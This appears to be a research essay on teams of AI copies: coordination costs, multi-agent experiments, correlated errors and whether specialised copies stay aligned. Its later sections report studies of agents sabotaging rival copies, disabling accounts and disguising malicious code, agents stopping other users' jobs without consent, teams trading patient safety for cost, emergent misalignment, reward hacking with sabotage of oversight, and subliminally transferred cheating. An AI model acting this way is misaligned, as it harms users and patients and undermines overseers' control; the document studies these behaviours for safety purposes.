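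In an earlier version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs note that a less capable AI can coexist with a better one if it needs much less computing power. Suppose a small model uses one unit of computing power per attempt and solves 80% of problems, while a large one uses ten units and solves them all. If the small model runs first and passes on its failures, average use is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units per problem, compared with 10 for using the large model every time. However, the small model has to detect its own failures. If it detects only half of them, average use falls to 2 units, but a tenth of the answers are wrong.

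Ide and Talamàs assume that adapting a general model to a particular firm costs almost nothing, and they leave for later work the case where some industries need specialised models. Their results apply more to how people would work with copies of one AI than to how its specialists would work with one another.

### Which costs copies could avoid

Human organisations become less efficient as they grow for at least three reasons, according to *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026). People have limited attention and memory, they fail to pass on much of what they know when they hand work to someone else, and they have their own careers to think about. Imas and colleagues argue that copies of one AI need not have these problems, and Patel expects miscommunication and conflicts of interest to disappear from his firm for the same reason. Whether copies avoid a problem depends on which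 problem it is and on whether the copies have specialised.

| Cost | Identical copies | Specialised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Paid once for all copies | Paid once per speciality |
| Communication | Lower than for people | Rises as the copies diverge |
| Conflicting interests | Mostly gone among the copies | May return if training changes their aims |
| Knowing whom to ask | No use asking, since all know the same things | Remains |
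| Joining the parts | Remains wherever the work is divided | Remains, and can be harder |
| Checking work | Remains, because copies share blind spots | Remains, but their errors may differ |

The clearest saving from copying an AI is in training, because each of Jones's inventors has to reach the frontier of knowledge separately. A developer also has to keep paying for training as the frontier moves, but each round serves all the copies.

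AI copies can communicate more easily than people, who have to compress what they know into a meeting or a memo. Copies can exchange whole documents, half-finished calculations and complete records of their work, but they still have to process what they receive. Suppose 100 copies each write 10,000 tokens of notes. If every copy reads everyone else's notes, they write 1 million tokens and read 99 million. Summaries of 500 tokens would reduce the reading to about 5 million, but a summary can leave out a detail that another copy needed. Like people, copies have to choose between reading too much and missing something, although they can read far more before it becomes a problem. Early experience with AI teams suggests that the overhead can be large. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites an estimate by Toby Ord that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the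 same score on one benchmark (see "How well do teams of AI copies work together?").

Interests can conflict in a large team because each person gets a small share of what the team produces and so has less reason to work hard. Someone whose contribution is indispensable can also demand more by threatening to withhold it. Becker and Murphy suggest that traditional families could divide their work extensively because their members cared about one another, which reduced both problems. AI copies that receive no share of the output have no such reason to shirk. A developer who can start another copy of any specialist doesn't depend on a particular one, although the second problem could return if different companies owned the specialists.

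The principal–agent problem also exists between the copies and the people they work for. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) defines its cost for AI as the gap between the objective an AI pursues and the welfare of the person it acts for. If the original model has such a gap, every exact copy has it too, so the copies could cooperate perfectly with one another and still all serve their user badly.

Knowing whom to ask remains a problem because of how knowledge is distributed. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), Ide and Talamàs assume that an agent learns whether it can solve a problem only by trying. Under that assumption, it is more efficient for agents to try one after another than all at once, because the second then doesn't spend time on problems the first can solve. A developer with plenty of computing power could still send each problem to every specialist at once and get an answer sooner, but with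 ten specialists she would pay for ten attempts. She would also need to recognise the right answer. And this approach doesn't help a specialist that doesn't realise it needs help, like the Swahili translator who had no reason to ask about the ambiguous word.

Joining the parts is hard for a related reason. *The Turing Valley* considers two-sided problems, where an agent needs to know enough about both sides. Ide and Talamàs mainly have a person and an AI in mind, but they note that the model could also describe two kinds of AI.

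Suppose that a medical specialist can handle 90% of medical difficulties but only 30% of language difficulties, and that a Swahili specialist has the opposite strengths. If the two sides of a problem are equally likely to be easy or hard independently of each other, then

- either specialist alone solves 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the problems
- the two of them, each trying the whole problem separately, solve 27 + 27 − 9 = 45%, because both can solve the same 9%
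- the two of them solve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% if they can combine their partial answers perfectly

The difference between 45% and 81% depends on whether partial answers fit together. Fast communication may make it easier for copies to combine them, but not if neither copy can tell which part of its answer the other needs. Becker and Murphy make the same point about historians. If each studied only a few years, they would know those years better but have to consult several colleagues to explain any event with earlier causes.

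People sometimes solve this by learning both subjects. Becker and Murphy observe that joint degrees are more common in law and economics than in health economics, which they attribute to the much greater investment a medical degree requires. For an AI, the extra training is affordable because all the copies share its cost. But a model trained on two skills separately may not learn to use them together, as happened in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

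Identical copies also lack an advantage that human teams get from their members' differences. In an example by Imas and colleagues, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A team's productivity is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which penalises weakness at either skill. Anyone working alone scores 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills and so scores 5. An AI that scored 4 at both skills would beat every individual, but a team of its identical copies would still score 4, below the mixed team.

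Specialising the copies would restore the advantage. If one copy improved to 9 at coding and another to 9 at writing, and each kept its score of 4 at the other skill, a team with equal numbers of each would average 6.5 at both. If each forgot the other skill and fell to 1, the team would average 5, the same as the people. Forgetting therefore matters even in a team, because in this model the copies' weaker skills still count towards the result.

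Shared weaknesses make checking less useful. Suppose a worker makes a mistake in 10% of tasks and a checker misses a tenth of mistakes. If the checker's blind spots are unrelated to the worker's, mistakes get through in only 1% of tasks. If the checker is a copy that misses exactly the mistakes it would have made itself, mistakes get through in all 10%. Real copies would fall in between, because the same model can give different answers on different attempts and can often spot an error when it rereads an answer. In much of software and mathematics, a program can test the result, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the copy's judgment. A specialist with different training might catch mistakes that a copy would miss, but it would know less about the work it was checking.

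### The work behind a simple interface

Someone has to run the tests, choose the specialists and repair their mistakes. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, start from the idea that no model can be general, accurate and simple at once. They argue that broad AI models move this tradeoff from their users to the organisations that provide and deploy them. A chatbot is simple for its users, who can type in questions on almost any subject, but engineers and compliance staff deal with the complexity behind it.

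At Morgan Stanley, for example, a tool called Debrief summarizes a financial adviser's client meeting, drafts an email and updates records in under a minute. These tasks used to take half an hour. To make the tool work, the bank needs data systems that meet its regulators' requirements, procedures for managing the model's risks, and a group of specialists to oversee it.

The same thing happened in finance. BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights trained mainly on financial material, beat earlier general models on financial tasks but was worse at other subjects. GPT-4, a more complex model trained on more varied data, then outperformed it on finance while remaining much broader. Hasan and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can improve both breadth and accuracy if they accept more hidden complexity.

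Their framework does not measure how much complexity moves, or whether it takes more work to handle in its new place. Moving it can save a lot of work. Hasan and colleagues cite Tesler's law, a design rule that every system has some complexity nobody can remove. Computer scientist Larry Tesler thought software was worth making more complicated inside if that saved each user a minute a day. With a million users, that would save about 16,700 hours every day. Much of the hidden work, like training, can be done once and serve everyone.

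A user of a system of specialised copies may see a single chat window, but the developer has to direct each request to a specialist, test the specialists and update them when the base model changes. This work grows roughly in proportion to the number of specialities. If every pair of specialists can affect each other's work, the number of pairs to test grows much faster, from 45 with ten specialities to 4,950 with a hundred.

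*The Headless Firm* (2026) argues more optimistically that AI agents could coordinate through one shared protocol, leaving firms to pay mainly for verification and governance. Its deliberately simplified model predicts that these costs would grow with the amount of work instead of the number of interactions. But the model assumes that coordination costs grow slowly, which is most plausible when each request needs only one specialist and least plausible for tasks that combine the work of several.

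## How well do teams of AI copies work together?

Developers already run teams of AI copies, so researchers can measure some of the drawbacks of teamwork directly. Each member is usually an agent, a copy of a model that uses tools such as web search and keeps working until it finishes a task. Most teams use copies with the same weights but different instructions. Few experiments use copies with separately trained weights, so researchers know more about coordination than about teams of true specialists.

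### A lead agent and its workers

In the usual design, one agent leads and the others work for it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an example from June 2025, in which a user wants a list of all board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500.

1. The lead agent plans the research and saves the plan, because the system cuts off its working memory beyond 200,000 tokens.
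2. It starts several subagents, typically three to five, and gives each a part of the question.
3. The subagents search at the same time. Each sees only its own instructions and search results, and reports what it finds.
4. The lead combines the reports and starts more subagents if something is missing.
5. Another agent adds the citations.

Subagents can duplicate work when the lead's instructions are vague. In an early version, the lead assigned subagents to research the semiconductor shortage with little further detail. One looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Early leads also started as many as 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic improved the system by telling the lead how many subagents to use for different kinds of question, and by having it give each one a goal, a format for the answer and clear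 limits.

Subagents can duplicate each other's work because identical weights give them the same general knowledge but no shared information about the job. When a subagent finds a director's name, the name is added to its context (the text it has read and written so far) but not to its weights, so no other copy has the name until the subagent puts it in a message or a shared file. Patel hopes copies will eventually exchange internal states, but the teams in these experiments communicate in writing.

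A message also helps only if the sender realises that a fact is important and the others take it seriously. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested this with groups of four copies choosing between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts known to all four copies favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one copy favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. For most models, groups chose correctly after a discussion only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Groups of Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Human groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and having identical weights did not prevent most models from making the same mistake.

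### Where the gains came from

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as its lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2%. The single agent failed the question about board members because searching one step at a time was too slow. But a team typically uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, and about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. On BrowseComp, a separate test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The subagents had no specialised training, so most of the gain probably came from using more tokens in parallel. Anthropic gives much the same explanation, and warns that most programming tasks have fewer parts that agents can do at the same time than research does.

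OpenAI used a far larger team on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven math problems with a million-dollar prize. The equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At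 that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down, and encouraged them to try different approaches. Later it put the most useful findings from each group into new instructions. The group that found the proof had received such instructions. Nearly 100 of the agents had already solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours, and OpenAI gave their solution to the larger team.

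Working in parallel clearly saved time. If 10,000 agents wrote for the full 88 hours, a single copy would need about a century to write as much. Pooling the findings probably helped too. OpenAI did not report using specialists with separately trained weights. The agents ran on the same internal model and differed in their instructions and in what they had already tried. OpenAI also switched to a further trained version of that model during the effort. It has not published a comparison with fewer agents, or with the same number working alone, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed. The earlier result came from about a hundredth as many agents, which suggests that the model's own ability mattered a great deal.

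An experiment on finding security flaws in software comes closer to isolating the effect of cooperation. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects. For comparison, it assigned independent agents to search sections of the same projects. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, so the team found about three times as many per token. But roughly half of the team's finds were outside the core code that the independent agents were assigned to search. Within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

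The team thus did better largely because it was free to choose where to search. Its members did begin to specialise, building tools and concentrating on particular kinds of flaw, without any change to their weights. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so a developer who wanted to find as many as possible would use both methods.

### One agent against a team on the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computation. In one kind of team, the members worked independently, while in the other three they communicated through a lead, with each other, or both.

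| Task | One agent's score | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information online | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Typed computer commands | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent. Financial analysis gained the most because it divides naturally. One agent can read the news about a company while another studies its filings and a third looks at its operations. Even the independent team, whose members never communicated, did 57% better than a single agent on this task. Communication therefore accounted for less than a third of the best team's gain.

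The steps in each planning task had to be done in order. To make a wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A team with a lead assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs didn't need their own agents, since looking up a recipe took a moment and every agent could see the inventory.

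Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimated that a team needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent to perform equally well. Their formula correctly predicted the best design in 87% of the cases held back to test it, but it explained only 37% of the variation in scores. The teams had at most four agents and used models from 2025, so the 45% threshold may not apply to current teams.

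In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight members. In larger teams, each agent used more tokens as coordination took up more of the work. Tokens per agent don't measure the quality of the applications, so a larger team could still be worth the extra tokens.

A developer may not need a team when its members would differ only in their instructions and tools. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026) had a single agent play all the roles in turn within one conversation. It performed about as well as the teams on tests of programming, mathematics, question answering and planning, and it cost less because it didn't have to reprocess the work from earlier roles. Suppose each of four roles adds 1,000 tokens to a shared record. A single agent can keep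 its earlier calculations in memory and process 4,000 tokens in total. Four separate agents, each processing the record up to the end of its own turn, process 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 = 10,000 tokens.

A single agent has to play the roles one after another, so it gives up the speed that made the Navier–Stokes team possible. The method also depends on every role using the same weights, because models with different weights can't use each other's stored calculations. A team of copies with separately trained weights could do things that one model playing several roles can't, but the copies would have to do the rereading that the single model avoids.

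### Work that nobody owns

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 records of AI teams at work, from seven software frameworks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises the 14 kinds of failure they found. Some came from the design of the system, such as unclear roles, and others from misunderstandings between agents or poor checking of the result. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that, in an early version of the study, clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough to fix the problems. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues also doubted that better models would be enough, because even a group of capable people can fail if it is badly organised.

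One such failure is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it by comparing a single programmer agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. Each had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

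Nobody could meet both goals. In the test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. With treatment at $4,000 and discharge at $500, the lowest possible average was

$$\frac{27 \times 4{,}000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = \$1{,}445$$

The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and saving money, and teams tended to choose saving money. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. The teams' programs also cost less to run, so the result shows that the teams were less cautious rather than less skilled.

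In a team, each programmer wrote one module. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Averaged across the models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team's. After Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This evidence is only suggestive, because another Claude model labelled these behaviours and knew how each run had ended.

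Having agents use group chats or review each other's work did not reliably help. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points over the ordinary team. Having the project manager write a safety specification before dividing the work raised it by 15 points, and doing both raised it by 32. The specification did not lead to more testing, so it probably worked by making each programmer more cautious.

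The combination was also the most reliable remedy in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. But on that task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others' gaps were 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the ability of its model, or even from how a team of the same model did on another task. Teams can also pick up bad habits from their members, which the section "Do specialised copies keep the original's goals?" covers.

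Coordination is harder still when agents work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team of separate agents achieved 30% when its members could message each other and 7% when they could not. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

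Unlike the copies in Patel's firm, these agents had no common goal, so the gap probably overstates the difficulty for such a firm. But some of the failures had little to do with conflicting interests. In group food orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as having only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the message had entered its context before it ordered only 47% to 67% of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had gone wrong, Opus 5 honoured the request in 46% of them in a plain rerun, and in 73% when the system blocked the agent from ordering until it had read its messages.

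Other remedies depended on the setting. For the computing budget, teams serving four or eight users beat the coordinator when they had a lead told to put the most valuable jobs first. At a simulated clinic, Opus 5's success rate rose from 71% to 95% when every agent was told to book urgent patients for the same day and to act on information from relatives. The coordinator scored 84% without those instructions.

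Practice at working together may also help. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) noted that many teams relied on elaborate instructions, and predicted that developers would train agents for teamwork instead. Newer models seem to work together better. When Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game, older models often abandoned their changes because of conflicts with other agents' work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and got most of its changes accepted. All the games were still bad, and appointing a chief executive or assigning roles made little difference.

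### Do teams defer to their experts?

A team of specialists is useful only if the others listen to the one who knows the answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a classic exercise: ranking 15 items by their importance to the survival of astronauts stranded on the Moon. One agent had NASA's reasoning about every item. Even when the others knew which agent was the expert, the team's errors were on average 82% higher than the expert's own.

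The non-experts tended to compromise. If the expert ranked a heater low and another agent ranked it high, someone would propose a place in the middle. Teams that compromised more did worse, and teams of eight did worse than teams of two. Compromising also meant that a member told to sabotage the ranking did little damage. These teams used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, small models that were already old in 2026.

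More capable models did better on ordinary tests. The table shows the percentage of questions that teams of four different models answered correctly. Each test had 100 questions.

| Test | Best member alone | Team not told who the expert is | Team told who the expert is | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU Pro) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
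| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Very hard questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Pappu and colleagues emphasise that teams fell up to 41% short of their expert, but that figure compares a team that wasn't told who the expert was with an ideal team that is right whenever any member is. Teams that were told who the expert was beat their best member working alone on four of the five tests, although some of the margins were small. These teams had unusually good information, because the researchers named the strongest member for each individual question. Teams that weren't told never beat their best member.

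A developer knows what each specialised copy was trained on, and can send a question to the right copy when its field is clear. Getting copies to defer to the right specialist is therefore mainly a problem for tasks that combine several fields and for questions that nobody can assign to a field.

### Shared blind spots

Asking several copies the same question helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that each of n copies estimates a number and that their errors have the same variance σ², a measure of how widely they scatter. If the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ, the error of the average has variance

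$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Adding copies shrinks the second part but leaves ρ unchanged. The table gives the share of one copy's error variance left after averaging.

| Correlation between errors | 9 copies | 100 copies | Any number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 1% | approaches 0% |
| 0.39 | 46% | 40% | at least 39% |
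| 0.6 | 64% | 60% | at least 60% |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a case that matches the middle row. The errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

Different models often make the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. (This 60% is an agreement rate, not a ρ of 0.6.) More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large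 Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select the right answer.

It is less clear whether specialising the copies would lower the correlation. The nearest evidence comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues, who studied a text-only model and a model based on it that could also read images. When both got a text question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, so learning to read images had evidently changed the model's mistakes on text very little. But this is only one pair, and training in medicine or law should change the answers to medical or legal questions much more. A direct test would compare copies' errors before and after training each on a different subject.

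Specialising could also make each copy less accurate outside its own field. Suppose it halved the correlation between copies' errors from 0.6 to 0.3 but raised each copy's error variance by half. Averaging many specialists would then leave 1.5 × 0.3 = 45% of a single ordinary copy's error variance, compared with 60% for averaging many ordinary copies. The team would improve even though each member got worse. If specialising more than doubled each copy's error variance, the team would get worse too.

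Copies also tend to make the same choices, which causes trouble when their choices need to differ. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a project the same name. In another, agents sharing a job queue sent it 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

Different instructions can break such ties without any training. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between a service that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. Only six jobs would be done if all nine chose the larger service, compared with an average of 7.4 if each chose at random with the best possible odds. Groups completed more jobs when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale by telling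 some groups of agents to prove a statement and others to disprove it.

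## Do specialised copies keep the original's goals?

Copies of an AI can diverge from the original, and from one another, in three ways. They can come to know different things. Training for one job can change how a copy behaves in other situations. And copies with identical weights can work towards different ends because they have different tasks. Patel, by contrast, expects almost no conflicts of interest among the AIs in his automated firm, because its managers and workers are copies of one mind.

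Two copies' knowledge starts to differ as soon as they begin work, but a developer can usually fix this with a shared file or by training the original on both copies' records. However, a copy that has the facts may still not act on them. Paliskara and colleagues ran a simulated clinic in which the details that made a case urgent were sometimes spread over two to five calls. Teams of Claude Opus 5 failed to book some of these patients in time, and in 57% of those failures the agent handling the case had every relevant fact when it last acted. Missing information was a bigger problem for Claude Sonnet 5. A single agent had all the facts at some point in only 47% of its failures.

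### Identical weights, different tasks

The goal "finish my task" refers to a different task for each copy. Philosophers call such goals indexical, because what "my" refers to depends on who uses it. Two football fans who both want "my team" to win can want opposite results. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, notes that if an agent's goals are indexical, its copies are separate agents whose success doesn't matter to the original. A goal such as "patients get accurate leaflets" means the same thing to every copy, so it gives them a common interest.

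Anthropic tested copies with incompatible tasks. In each run, three copies of one model had to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Of 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Even the Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

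A sensible manager wouldn't give three employees those instructions, so the experiment probably overstates how often copies would fight in a well-run firm. Milder conflicts come up whenever copies share something scarce. Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that worked for different users but shared a computing budget. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it, so the agents that interfered were sometimes helping the group.

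A developer could try to make copies identify with one another. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tested whether models would agree that another, identical running copy was the model itself. Before any training on what to identify with, fewer than 1% of responses agreed. A model trained to identify with its weights agreed in 70% of responses, and one trained to identify with its goal agreed in 80%. A model trained to identify with its own running process never agreed. The models were only answering questions, and might behave differently in a real dispute. Copies also don't need to think of each other as the same being to cooperate. It is probably simpler to give them a shared aim and someone to settle conflicts between their tasks.

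### Narrow training with broad effects

Specialising a copy changes its weights, which can affect its behaviour far outside its job. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming and expressed goals such as taking over the world, while a model trained on secure code did not. The team called this emergent misalignment, misalignment being behaviour or aims that conflict with what the developers intended. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the team had picked to show the effect, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

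In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recurring features, the team found a feature that they labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, bad examples make the model act more like the villains in its original training data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million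 web documents for the origin of similar features in open models and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Other researchers doubt that the model takes on a new character. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test question was to the harmful training examples in the original model's internal representations. After training, closer questions tended to get more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Prompting a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. Training examples written as requests for advice also caused significantly more misalignment than examples with the same content written as code. If this is right, a developer who has trained a medical adviser should look for side effects first in questions that resemble requests for medical advice.

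The effect is also less common than the first results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both of two training runs. Misalignment usually appeared late, after the models had learned most of the task, and stopping training before it appeared kept an average of 93% of the new skill. They could not inspect GPT-4o partway through training, so they lowered its learning rate to 3% of the usual value, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the skill. However, the two open models misaligned in both runs were among the largest, with 235 and 671 billion weights, and specialists made from leading models would also be large.

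Nearly all this evidence comes from training on deliberately harmful examples, which nobody would use to train a Swahili translator. Harmless training can still have smaller effects. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a finding by Rim and colleagues that ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5% in dense models. A bigger danger for a real specialist is a faulty grader. If a programming specialist can score well by exploiting a flaw in the tests, reinforcement learning will teach it to do so. Researchers call this reward hacking. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied a model that had learned reward hacking on real programming tasks, and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no general malice.

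### Traits that pass from teacher to student

If a specialist picks up a bad trait, distillation can pass it back to the original model, even through training data unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and named it subliminal learning. They made a model that preferred owls, had it write sequences of numbers, removed anything that wasn't a number, and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model came to prefer owls too. The preference transferred when both models came from the same base model, but not when a GPT-4.1 model taught a Qwen model.

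Their theory explains why a shared base matters. Let Δ be the weight change that gave the teacher its trait, and suppose the student still has the original weights. For some unrelated prompt, let J be the table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

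$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where η is the learning rate. A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. It usually takes the student some way towards that change, and the trait may come along. With a different base, the same weights do different things, and the argument fails.

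Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer between small models doesn't strictly require a shared base but is much stronger with one. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students became more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than any student in the control group, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of training text, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Specialised copies come from the same model, which is the condition most favourable to transfer.

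More complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher that cheated in every game against a chess program it could not beat honestly, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. Students trained only on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the untrained model. Skills passed the same way. A student trained on an expert letter-counter's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27% to 60% at counting letters.

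Researchers disagree about how often this would happen in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also weakened or vanished when the model's opening instructions differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues saw transfer with full fine-tuning, though in a model with only 160 million weights. They also found that transfer was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, as it does in multi-teacher distillation, than when it learned from the teacher's finished text.

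Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment on putting a specialist's learning back into the original, in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They trained copies of a model with 8 billion weights to give bad medical advice, bad sports advice or bad critiques. Each copy then taught a fresh copy of the original on harmless prompts, using on-policy distillation, so the student never trained on text the teacher wrote. The table shows how often each model gave misaligned answers and how much of the teacher's misalignment the student took on, a measure analogous to the recovery rate for skills.

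| Model | Misaligned answers | Share of teacher's misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.7% | 0% |
| Teacher | 83.3% | 100% |
| Student, varied everyday prompts | 67.2% | 79% |
| Student, mathematics prompts | 24.5% | 23% |

Removing misaligned answers from the student's own writing before each update did not help, so a developer can't make distillation safe just by inspecting the student's training text. The developer also has to check the teacher. Merging weights offers even less protection, because adding a specialist's weight changes also adds the ones that produced the bad trait.

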